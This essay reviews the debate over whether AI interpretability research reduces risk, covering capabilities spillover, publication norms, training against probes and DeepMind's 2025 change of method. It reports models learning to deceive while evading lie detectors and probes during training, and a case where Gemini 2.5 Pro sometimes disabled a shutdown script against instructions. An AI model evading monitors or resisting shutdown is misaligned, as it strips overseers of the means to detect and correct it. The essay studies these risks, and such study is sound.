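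This model is a counterexample to Segerie's suggestion that finding hidden patterns in data without experimenting would probably take a brilliant and perhaps dangerous model, because it was a specialist that couldn't do much else. A researcher could have found the same pattern without looking inside the model, by changing the lengths of the fragments and watching its answers, but she would first have had to suspect that length mattered.

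The companies reported that a simpler classifier based on their finding also worked on a separate group of patients. That is a better check than testing it on the same patients, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the companies did the work themselves. How a clinic handles blood samples can also affect the lengths of the fragments, so another laboratory should repeat the test with its own samples before anyone relies on it.

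### What a mature science might do

Some of Segerie's critics thought he was asking for results too soon. In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called his reasoning the wrong kind for novel science. Ngo argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Another commenter said that nobody claims current tools can predict the future, but thought that if researchers could reverse engineer GPT-4, they might be able to say how much further such systems could improve, and how fast.

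Segerie replied that Ngo's argument "proves too much", since people could use it to defend any line of research. Ngo answered that good candidates for a breakthrough have deep problems, fascinating phenomena and quick feedback from experiments, and that interpretability has all of these. These criteria rule out some research, but they don't show that interpretability will mature before the arrival of the systems it is supposed to predict. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes the more modest argument that it may be reasonable to wait and see before investing heavily in theory, but that people who take that view should hope somebody else is working on it.

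The model trained on Othello moves shows how studying a model's internals could contribute to such a theory. Segerie thought its skill at the game should have been enough to show that it represented the board internally. But a network might choose legal moves using many small rules of thumb, without keeping track of the board. When researchers altered the model's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to match the altered board.

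Commenters on Segerie's post discussed what the discovery of neurons that detect Othello positions meant for the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical theory of very wide networks. In that theory, what individual neurons respond to hardly changes during training, so a network would have to start with these neurons, which is extremely unlikely. The finding therefore counts against the theory as a full account of how networks learn, and researchers couldn't have learned this from the model's moves alone. One commenter still thought that researchers who want a theory should work on it directly and use interpretability to investigate where existing theories fail.

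Bushnaq compared interpretability with early quantum mechanics, which wasn't useful for much at first either. He expects researchers to find unknown algorithms inside language models. As a test of whether they understand these algorithms, he suggests they should be able to write ordinary code that handles language decently, without training a network, which nobody has come close to doing.

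## Does interpretability research do more harm than good?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie argues that interpretability research may do more harm than good. He expects its insights to speed up AI development, because anyone can use them, including people who want to make models more powerful. He also warns that training a model to satisfy an interpretability tool would ruin the tool, and thinks that weak explanations make people feel safer than they are.

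### Who would use a new insight?

Capabilities spillover is the use of safety research to make AI systems more powerful. Segerie expects a lot of it because speed and accuracy are easier to measure than safety. If researchers find that a tenth of a model's attention heads do nothing useful, a developer can delete them and measure the model's speed and accuracy the same day. A safety researcher has no test to show whether the change made the model less likely to betray people.

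A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a 2023 forum post, argued that more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and that capabilities is the easier problem. He concluded that interpretability was "net-bad". Another commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because one more solution adds little when a problem already has many, but a first workable approach could help enormously.

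The disagreement depends on how many capabilities improvements an interpretability insight produces for each alignment improvement, and on how fast each field is already moving. If, to use invented numbers, capabilities researchers find 100 improvements a year and alignment researchers find two, an insight that gives each group one more speeds up capabilities by 1% and alignment by 50%. Capabilities would gain proportionally more only if the insight produced more than 50 capabilities improvements for every alignment improvement. Segerie's argument about measurement is a reason to expect a lopsided ratio, but he doesn't estimate it.

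Spillover could also grow. Most improvements in model design have come from tinkering, but Segerie quotes Peter Barnett, who reported an argument that tinkering will get more expensive as models get larger. Developers might then look to interpretability for ideas.

### What two Stanford papers borrowed

Segerie's main example is that understanding induction heads led to better model designs. The two papers behind this claim are both about finding a replacement for attention that needs less compute. The compute attention needs roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length.

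In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) studied state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every token with every other. These models needed less computation than attention on long texts, but were worse at predicting language. To find out why, the team used two artificial tests. In one, based on Anthropic's work on induction heads, the model must recall the symbol that followed a special marker earlier on. In the other, it receives pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must give the number that goes with "a".

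Existing state-space models did badly on the tests, so the team designed a layer called H3 to pass them. One part of H3 records recent tokens, and another holds information over the whole sequence. Multiplying their outputs with other signals from the text lets the model compare distant tokens. The last column of the table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

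| Model | Marker test | Pairs test | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.8 |

H3 is a less clear case of spillover than it looks. It closed most of the gap with attention, but its special design adds much less once a model has a little attention to do the recalling. The best model in the table combines H3 with two attention layers, and Gated State Spaces, an older design that failed the marker test, comes within 0.2 of it when given the same two layers.

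Interpretability also deserves only part of the credit for H3. Fu and colleagues describe the layer as "loosely inspired by linear attention", an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention requires. They took mostly a test of behaviour from the induction-heads work. Segerie argues elsewhere in his post that such a test could have revealed the ability without looking inside a model. If so, he can't easily blame interpretability for what people did with the test.

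The second paper, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), generalised H3. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues chose their design with the help of tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Their 335-million-parameter model needed 20% less computing power to match an ordinary one.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the field saves 20% in about two and a half months (8 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 2.6). Hyena would have added that much progress only if its saving had held for large models and every developer had adopted it. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, commented on *Interpretability externalities case study* that as far as he knew, no advance whose developers credited interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art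 models.

*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains that a year after H3, designers replaced its fixed construction with one that depends on the input. The best-known result was Mamba, whose designers also used an induction-heads test. IBM and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba-style layers with attention. Some of Anthropic's work therefore contributed to commercial models, but as a test that helped designers compare ideas.

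### Stopping a model early

Segerie's other example is the paper on running models faster with a method much like the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional next word from a middle layer. If that word is "Paris" from layer 50 onward in an 80-layer model, stopping at layer 50 skips 30 layers, or about 38% of the computation for that word.

This example doesn't support the charge of spillover. The paper doesn't cite the logit lens, which appeared in 2020, and the idea it used is older than the lens. Elbayad and colleagues' *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019) had proposed letting language models stop before their final layer, and other researchers had done the same for image networks in 2016.

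### A better example from 2025

Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token of a text, even when that token means nothing. Researchers call this an attention sink. A head's attention across the tokens must add up to 100%, so when no token is relevant, the attention still has to go somewhere harmless.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts credits the study of attention sinks and of unusually large activations with many fundamental improvements to models. He counts these improvements as a benefit of interpretability, but Segerie would consider them a harm.

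Some of this work reached widely used models in 2025. OpenAI gave the attention heads in its open gpt-oss models a learned way to attend to nothing. Alibaba's Qwen team found that adding a gate after the attention step removed most attention sinks and improved performance, and built the gate into Qwen3-Next. So Chan's statement no longer holds if the study of attention sinks counts as interpretability.

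The gains were modest, about two points on a standard test of knowledge in the Qwen team's experiments. The team found its design by training and comparing some 30 variants. Looking at the sinks helped explain why the gate worked, but the discovery owed a lot to the trial and error that produces most such improvements. All the known cases of spillover look small compared with the effects of more computing power, better data and reinforcement learning.

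### Should researchers publish?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, expected the small effects to grow. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he encouraged researchers to keep private any results that could significantly advance capabilities. He supported interpretability and guessed that the field wasn't yet close to such results. But he thought that if it ever succeeded enough to matter, researchers would find serious capabilities improvements before their work made anyone safe. His preferred solution was a network of people at different organisations who would share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

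Soares admitted that secrecy slows research, and said it was much more important to stop publishing direct work on capabilities. A commenter, 1a3orn, thought he still underestimated the harm secrecy does. 1a3orn argued that tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults, though secrecy might be bearable if the field instead needed one great theoretical insight. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where everyone could easily look inside their models. By that standard, even the most generous estimate for Hyena is acceptable.

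In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a compromise in which researchers first show risky work to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. They knew of very few capabilities gains from interpretability, but didn't find this reassuring, because tools too weak to improve a model are probably also too weak to make it safe. They also expected a few publications to do most of the good or harm, so a series of harmless papers wouldn't show that the next one was safe.

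Several researchers gave their own views in the same post. Casper pointed out that techniques for making models easier to interpret often make them perform worse, so capabilities researchers have little reason to adopt these techniques. OpenAI's sparse models, which need far more computing power than equally capable ordinary ones, are a later example. Casper also thought that work too dangerous to publish was often not worth doing at all. Nanda likewise cared more about which projects people choose than about what they publish afterwards. He told newcomers to worry less, since a first project without a mentor was unlikely to advance capabilities by accident.

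Bushnaq was more worried because he thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that this much insight could also lead to huge capabilities gains. If he is right, researchers can't avoid spillover by choosing safer topics, because the knowledge they need is itself dangerous. At some point the benefits of secrecy would outweigh its drawbacks, but someone would have to recognise that point before publishing.

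One commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* feared that if only cautious people withhold their work, the teams that move fastest will be those that assume more capable models are automatically aligned.

### Training on what a tool reads

Developers can also do harm by using an interpretability tool to train a model. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie calls this theory of impact "particularly dangerous" and cites a warning from the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

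Suppose a probe reads deception from one direction in a model's activations, and training penalises high readings. Training can lower the penalty either by making the model honest or by changing how the activations represent deception, so that the probe no longer detects it. In a layer with two neurons, the information might move from neuron A, which the probe reads, to neuron B, which it doesn't. Both solutions lower the penalty equally, so training may find whichever is easier to reach. If it finds the second, the developer has a deceptive model that the probe doesn't flag. OpenAI's experiment with penalising written reasoning had a similar result.

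Rejecting finished models puts much less pressure on the tool than training against it. Suppose half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, and the tool catches 90% of these with no false alarms. A developer who starts again after every alarm will end up with a deceptive model about 9% of the time instead of 50%. Any deceptive model that passes is one the tool misses, but a few restarts don't push each model towards evading the tool the way thousands of small updates to its weights could.

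Cundy and Gleave tested the danger in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They let a lie detector influence which of a model's answers earned a reward. When the model tried out new answers during reinforcement learning, it could learn to evade the detector and deceive in more than 85% of cases. It became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if the training kept it close enough to its original behaviour. When the model learned from a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25% for detectors of realistic accuracy.

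*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied programming tasks that a model could cheat on. Some models learned to give deceptive answers that the probe no longer flagged. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal representations even without a penalty from the probe, so a probe can become unreliable even if nobody trains against it. Models were again honest when training combined a strong enough penalty with a strong enough limit on how far the model could move from its starting point.

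These experiments suggest that Yudkowsky's warning is too absolute, since training against a detector sometimes worked. But the researchers already knew which answers were deceptive, so they could check whether the model had become honest or had learned to evade the detector. A developer who relied on the detector because she had no other way to recognise deception couldn't make that check.

Goodfire reported a more practical use in *Features as Rewards* (2026). The company used probes to reward a model for correcting or withdrawing claims it had probably made up. The trained model made up 58% fewer claims than the original, though this figure includes help from the probes while the model was running. As a safeguard, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which training couldn't alter.

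The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already named this general approach "the most forbidden technique" in March 2025. He argued that developers should never train on the signals they use to monitor a model, because they will lose those signals when they need them most. Goodfire's frozen copy addresses part of his objection. The model being trained can still learn to write text that the copy misjudges, but people can notice this by checking factual claims against other sources. A reward for good intentions would be much harder to check.

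Other methods use a model's internals during training without rewarding the model for what a reading of them shows. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues added the direction for an unwanted trait, such as flattery, to the model's activations while training it on bad data. The weights then needed to change less in that direction, and when the researchers stopped adding it, the model showed less of the trait than one trained normally. Casademunt and colleagues blocked unwanted directions instead. Neither method gives the model a score to game, though the model could still learn the trait in some other way. Whichever method developers use, they need at least one good test that is not used in training.

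In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Rohin Shah wrote that dual use and gaming seem to apply to every technique for building aligned models, not just interpretability. He suggested that Segerie should have called his post "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie largely accepted this. He replied that he thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and that he had picked interpretability as a fairly narrow target to practise his writing on.

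Shah is right that developers can also spoil a behavioural test by training on it. But they can then still check the model's internals. If they train on the internals as well, they may have no independent check left. This is a good reason to be more careful with interpretability tools than with other training signals, though it doesn't count against using them for audits.

### Explanations that reassure too much

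An explanation can be convincing even when it is wrong. Segerie's examples include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. Some kinds hardly changed, which means they couldn't have been showing what the network had learned. Other kinds did change, so Segerie went too far in concluding from the test that most such methods are misleading.

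The problem may be worse for newer tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary English. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, warns that such a tool can "hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor", and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description. A fluent sentence such as "the model wants to help the user" is also more persuasive than a coloured patch on a photograph. Researchers can test a description by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies, but a busy safety team may be tempted to skip the test.

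Segerie's complaint that people judged interpretability results too generously was fair in 2023, but it has been much less fair since 2025, when researchers published disappointing comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods.

The most political charge in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is that some safety research helps to legitimise capabilities work at the big AI companies. The essay quotes a claim that many people who say they do alignment research are mainly trying to make the field look respectable. Near the end, it says that its main objection to interpretability may be that it supports the idea that people must build dangerous AI systems and then align them.

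Richard Ngo particularly disagreed with this. He strongly opposed arguments that people shouldn't do useful work because it will encourage others to do bad things. He wrote that such arguments can be right in theory, but in practice "perfect is often the enemy of the good". He also thought that making AI safe by design, which Segerie wanted, depends on understanding what happens inside the networks. Segerie answered that people still have to weigh the good against the bad.

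Ngo's rule seems a sensible reply to the charge about legitimacy. A company that wants to look responsible can point to its behavioural tests or safety policies as easily as to its interpretability research, and Segerie recommended both. The rule doesn't help with false explanations, because the problem there is faulty work rather than the misuse of good work. The remedy is to test the work better.

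Clear evidence of harm would be a company releasing a dangerous model because an interpretability tool had wrongly indicated that it was safe. No such case is publicly known. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, interpretability instead made the model look slightly worse. But the risk will grow if the tools become good enough for companies to rely on them.

### Can anyone measure the net effect?

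Nobody has measured whether interpretability research has made AI more or less dangerous overall. Researchers could at least study the spillover by tracing which design papers credit interpretability, checking whether large developers adopted the papers' ideas, and estimating how much computing power those ideas saved. This would miss influences that papers don't mention and anything companies learned from their own unpublished work.

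The effect on people's careers is even less clear, and neither Segerie nor Nanda had figures for it. Segerie suspected that *Distill*, an online journal known for its beautiful interpretability articles, drew readers into machine learning and so sped up capabilities. But Nanda wrote in the comments on *Interpretability externalities case study* that persuading capabilities researchers to switch to interpretability "seems like a win".

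The known spillovers would have saved developers a few months at most, and probably much less, while probes already help block misuse of commercial models, so the research has probably done more good than harm so far. But this record is weak evidence of what would happen if researchers came to understand models as well as Bushnaq hopes to, because both the benefits and the spillovers could then be far larger than any so far.

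## How should interpretability be judged against other safety research?

Even if interpretability does more good than harm, a researcher might do more good in another part of AI safety. Segerie compares the options by asking how each would reduce risk, step by step. Some critics thought nobody can judge basic science this way, so they rejected his conclusion even where they agreed with him about the state of the field.

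### Working backwards or forwards

Ngo's comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticised alignment researchers in general for what he called "backchaining", which means starting from the outcome they want and working back step by step to something they could do today. He wanted more "forward-chaining", in which researchers start from what they can investigate now and follow whatever gives them useful feedback. He thought most machine learning researchers had the opposite fault. He also thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was enough to recommend it.

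He also objected to Segerie's many arguments of the form "I don't see how X". Nobody can see how to do something, he replied, until someone invents a way to do it. That is true, but it also applies to things that can't be done at all. One commenter compared the search for ways to control advanced AI with medieval attempts to build a perpetual motion machine. Those inventors got quick feedback, since every machine soon stopped, but it took a sound theory to show that no such machine could work. There is no generally accepted proof that interpretability is hopeless, so the comparison isn't direct evidence against it, but it does show that researchers may not be able to tell from experiments alone whether a problem is hard or impossible.

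Segerie had answered Ngo that people could defend any research this way, and Ngo had named quick feedback as one sign of a good candidate. Later work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows a gap in that test. Researchers could easily measure how accurately an SAE reproduced a model's activations and how few dictionary entries it used. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that improved both measures. The team later said that in the first six months it had learned little about its real question, whether SAEs could give a readable description of any activation. Quick feedback helps only if researchers measure the right thing, and to choose it they need some idea of what the work is for.

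A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* made a related point about superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. In the summer of 2023, many people were excited about a supposed new one called LK-99. Someone had suggested that the way to produce more superconductors was to understand how they work, since people could then design one that was easier to make. The commenter saw several problems with this:

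- People may look for a satisfactory theory and not find one.
- If they do find one, designing a cheap and practical material is a separate problem, and they could fail at that for decades too.
- They can also make progress without the theory, for example by recording how different materials behave.

The commenter thought the same was true of neural networks. Explaining a circuit answers certain kinds of questions, and using the answers to build a safe system takes further work. Understanding doesn't all go into "a big bucket labeled 'Understanding'" that people can later draw on for whatever they need.

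This seems right, and it is enough to defeat Ngo's claim that understanding needs no further justification, but it doesn't show that interpretability produces useless understanding. Another commenter instead compared the field with mechanical engineering. Watchmakers, gunsmiths and opticians had no interest in astronomy, but their advances eventually made the James Webb Space Telescope possible. Similarly, interpretability researchers might pursue goals that turn out to be useless for alignment but build useful tools along the way.

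The two sides also dispute how much each has to prove. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Vaintrob points out that a blanket critique has to show that interpretability makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of possible futures. A reply may therefore rely on plausible but unproven assumptions. This rule is fair for deciding whether anyone should do interpretability. It helps much less in deciding how many people should, because a plan that works in one future out of ten may deserve a few researchers but not most of them.

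### Shah's bet on new tools

Shah defended interpretability by describing his team's work at DeepMind as mainly a bet on creating new "affordances", meaning new things people can do with a model. These could support new alignment methods or strengthen old ones, so his case did not depend on a single plan.

One of Shah's examples was debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue for different answers and criticise each other's arguments. If a tool could automatically identify what a model was thinking about when it answered, the debaters could also criticise each other's internal reasoning, though Shah wasn't sure how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. A tool might also find the consideration on which a model's answer depended. Testers could then construct a case in which that consideration changes but the right answer doesn't, and see whether the model makes a mistake.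 Interpretability could also help investigators explain why an AI system did something alarming but not disastrous. They would want to know whether it was deceiving them, exploiting a badly specified goal or just missing a fact, and its behaviour might look the same in all three cases.

Shah preferred to push the limits of what interpretability could do and watch for tools as they appeared, rather than choose projects by working backward from these uses. He thought it was very difficult to predict which tools would exist after several more years of work. He had become less excited about tracing the circuits for small algorithmic tasks by hand, because such projects kept using the same well-tested techniques, although they still taught researchers something.

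Shah's position lies between Ngo's and Segerie's. He could name possible uses for the research, but he didn't require each project to lead to one. Segerie could still object that other research might produce better tools. Shah's interest in practical tasks partly answers this objection, because researchers who keep trying such tasks will find out if their tools are useless.

At the end of 2023, Nanda reviewed his longlist and noted Segerie's extensive criticism of it, but wrote that he largely agreed with the responses from Ngo and Shah. He stood by his key point that interpretability could help in a number of ways. He was undecided about whether researchers should think about theories of impact day to day or just try to do good science and pick up easy, useful results. Either way, he thought it better to have many theories in mind than to reason carefully back from one "specific and fragile"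 theory.

Having many theories of impact protects a researcher if the theories fail for different reasons, but offers little protection against an objection that applies to many of them. Segerie made such an objection to many of Nanda's theories, arguing that another method would reach the goal more directly.

### Fourteen projects out of sixteen

Ngo did agree with Segerie that, judging by the figures in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. At the end of the June 2023 round of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety engineering, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons at Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. Segerie also worried about SERI MATS, a mentoring programme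 for new researchers. Its interpretability streams were among the hardest to get into, and he had seen people try hard, get rejected and lose motivation.

These figures measure beginners' preferences, which may differ from where the field puts its effort. Segerie was less confident that too many senior researchers did interpretability. Conjecture and Redwood Research had partly moved away from it, while Apollo Research, DeepMind and OpenAI had new teams working on it. He was particularly critical of the work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and asked for a written plan of what they expected to achieve.

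The organiser of that round of ARENA disputed Segerie's reading of the projects. The projects were meant to give people engineering skills and practice at working in a group, and were not originally meant to favour safety topics. Many participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people who did it. When the programme asked how their views had changed, some had become more positive about mechanistic interpretability and some less, but they had more uniformly become positive about technical safety research as a whole. The organiser had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety work, but conceded that ARENA might have concentrated on it too much.

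This is a good answer to the charge that interpretability takes researchers away from other safety work. It also suggests that people choose the subject partly because of who is teaching nearby. Another commenter had noticed promising students working hard on mechanistic interpretability because they deferred to a few organisations and individuals. Since the field is small, whoever runs a well-known programme or publishes a list of open problems can affect what a whole year's newcomers work on. A topic's popularity is therefore weak evidence of how promising it is.

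Segerie thought one more hour of interpretability should be compared with one more hour of other research, especially since the field was short of money. Someone replied that researchers are not interchangeable. Interpretability gives quick feedback, has settled methods and suits people with a background in machine learning. Someone who moves to a vaguer problem may never feel they are making progress, or even be sure what the problem is, and people rarely do good work in that state.

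Advising people to switch to a neglected topic can backfire if some of them then leave safety research. Suppose ten newcomers want to do interpretability, where a year of each person's work is worth 5 units, while a year on some neglected topic is worth 8. If all ten switch and stay, the total rises from 50 to 80. If four of them lose interest and leave, the total falls to 48, slightly less than if nobody had switched.

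One commenter said interpretability was almost the only thing junior researchers could productively work on. Segerie disagreed, saying that he had seen plenty of young people work on it unproductively and that writing code isn't the same as being productive. SERI MATS also offered about a dozen streams, so newcomers could learn by working on other subjects.

Programmes can avoid most of this problem by teaching several subjects before people form a preference. Segerie reported in his later review that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good (a series of bootcamps where he had taught) had broadened what they teach.

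More recent estimates of the field's size don't settle whether interpretability has too many people. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on other AI safety work, such as governance. If that is roughly right, governance was less neglected by then than Segerie had suggested in 2023, though the totals don't show how many of the 600 worked on interpretability. Private investors have also started funding interpretability. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026. Its investors probably wouldn't have given that money to governance charities, so this growth takes little money from Segerie's preferred causes, though it may still draw people away from them.

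### Would the same argument rule out most alignment work?

Shah suggested that Segerie's post was really an argument against almost all alignment research, and Segerie largely accepted this. But only some of the post's objections apply that broadly.

Segerie is clearly right that the world would still be in danger if researchers completely solved interpretability. He points out that atomic bombs remain dangerous even though people fully understand how they work. He also asks readers to consider which risks on a list from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, interpretability would solve. He thinks at least half don't directly involve deception or interpretability. But a perfect method for aligning a model wouldn't stop people from misusing AI either.

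The charge also applies to the worry that interpretability research advances capabilities. Training on human feedback began partly as alignment research and became one of the main ways of turning language models into useful products. The known spillovers from interpretability look minor by comparison.

The objections about feasibility and alternatives apply less readily to other technical safety research. Doubt about whether anyone can list a model's features is not a reason to doubt tests for dangerous capabilities. If prompting finds a hidden behaviour more often than an SAE does, that is a reason to switch to another kind of technical safety research, not to leave the field. Segerie's more specific objections therefore support a modest change in what alignment researchers do, and he relies mainly on the general ones to argue for a move into governance.

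Segerie's central argument for governance is that there is a level of coordination "above which we don't die", and no such threshold for interpretability. Even if that is true, we would still need to know how hard the threshold is to reach, and how much a small improvement helps if the world falls short of it. Segerie also needs to show that one more person brings the world closer to safety by working on coordination than by working on alignment, and Ngo complained that he had mostly asserted this. Ngo thought coordination was valuable, but that most research on it was shallow because it helped people act now but not work out how to do better in the long term. Segerie conceded that he hadn't yet made the positive case, and said he would gladly return to alignment once the world could avoid catastrophes from misuse and gross negligence.

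Shah also asked what his team should do instead if it wanted to build aligned models. Segerie answered that it should make more use of DeepMind's name. He understood that DeepMind's safety team had limited places, and he thought people outside the big companies could do interpretability because it needed little computing power or prestige. DeepMind's researchers could then write papers that help with coordination, like their earlier work on testing models for extreme risks.

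This division of labour was reasonable in 2023, when much of the work used GPT-2, but it fits later work less well. Only Anthropic could have steered an unreleased Claude model during its safety tests, and only Google could have developed probes on Gemini's own activations. Outsiders can study open models, but a safety team inside a company now has an advantage in interpretability that Segerie didn't account for in his advice.

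### A deadline and a rejection

In 2025 two prominent people gave opposite advice about how much effort to put into interpretability. In his April essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. He feared that extremely capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before anyone could look inside them properly. He called on other companies to put more resources into the work. He also supported controls on exports of advanced chips to China, partly because a lead for democratic countries would give interpretability more time to mature. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

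This is the kind of theory of impact Segerie had asked for, with a purpose, an order of events and a date against which it can be checked. AuditBench gives little reason to think the field was close to the goal in early 2026, since good prompts usually found more of the hidden behaviours than the interpretability tools did. But a missed deadline wouldn't prove Amodei wrong about priorities. If powerful systems arrive on his schedule and the tools are late, he could argue that companies should have invested more in interpretability, while Segerie could argue that they should have invested in something else.

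In May, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to this kind of optimism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of effort had predictably produced few useful results, because neural networks are complex systems whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. Weather forecasters, similarly, work with fronts and pressure systems, not individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended working from the top down with representation engineering, which includes probes and steering.

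In 2023, Segerie told readers to ask what Hendrycks would do, and joked that the argument was over because Hendrycks wasn't doing interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay supports Segerie less than this suggests, because it specifically rejects building explanations upwards from small parts. Representation engineering, which needs access to a model's internals, was one of the two developments that made Segerie more hopeful about interpretability.

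The argument from complexity is also weaker than it seems. Living cells are complex too, yet many drugs work by blocking a single protein. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* mentioned that doctors can now direct the immune system against some cancers, although much about it remains mysterious. So some behaviour of a complex system may depend on a part that researchers can find and change. Researchers would need experiments to learn whether this is true of deception, because complexity alone doesn't settle it.

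### DeepMind changes its method

In December 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, explained a change of direction in "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability". Instead of aiming to reverse engineer networks completely, the team would choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and try to make measurable progress on them by whatever method worked. Disappointing results with SAEs were part of the reason. The team also pointed out that current models show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only theorised about, so researchers can study it directly.

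Under the new approach, a project needs a "North Star", a long-term goal that would help with safety, and a "proxy task", which researchers can try on today's models to measure progress towards that goal. The North Star might be to test a future model fairly even if it recognises the test. The proxy task could then be to suppress a current model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Before starting, researchers should ask whether success at the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

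Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly thinks "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that lies strategically. Researchers are therefore supposed to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the task without advancing the goal, and to replace the task if that happens.

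DeepMind's team lets researchers explore something out of curiosity without first choosing a task, provided that they study a realistic model and set a time limit. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. When the time is up, researchers have to show that what they learned helps with some task, which they may choose after exploring. If a project is about understanding, the task can be as simple as predicting an experiment's result and checking it. One commenter welcomed this and quoted the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a scientific framework gains its status by solving problems that its practitioners consider acute.

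Researchers should also try the simplest method first. The team's example began with a model that seemed to resist being turned off. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems on a computer and had been warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model could disable the computer's shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown.

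DeepMind's team read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction mattered more. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, and they did not go on to examine its activations. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after this clarification. DeepMind's team couldn't look inside those models to find out why, so the simplest method explained Gemini's behaviour but not the Codex models' remaining resistance.

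### What the team accepted from 2023

By December 2025 the team agreed with much of what Segerie had written, although the people it credits with making its points earlier include Casper, Greenblatt and Potts but not him. The table compares the main objections from 2023 with the team's position.

| Objection from 2023 | DeepMind team's position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| There is no clear way to reverse engineer a large model | Accepted as a reason to stop aiming for it, but the team can't rule out success with more time |
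| Other methods usually do the job better | Accepted as something to test in each project, but not as a general rule |
| Researchers should explain how their work would reduce risk | Mostly accepted, but exploratory projects may find their purpose later |
| The field judges its own results too generously | Accepted: new methods should be compared with simple ones on tasks that matter |
| Results on toy models are weak evidence | Mostly accepted: such projects need a more convincing purpose |
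| The field has too many aims | Accepted for a single project, but the team still wants to use its skills on many problems |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | Not accepted as a reason to stop: hidden goals and scheming remain targets |
| Interpretability could speed up capabilities | Not among the team's reasons for changing course |
| Governance deserves the effort more | Not accepted: the team stayed with technical work |

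The team therefore adopted much of Segerie's advice about how to do interpretability but little of his advice about whether to do it. It continued because of its comparative advantage. People who have spent years examining models know how to work with activations and are used to asking why a model did something, a question most machine learning researchers rarely ask. The team thought these skills were useful for many neglected safety problems.

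It defends the use of internals with Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8% on one set of evaluations, and the team couldn't think of a method it would expect to work better. This is a reasonable exception to Segerie's rule, but SAEs didn't improve on simple steering, so the example offers little support for the more elaborate tools.

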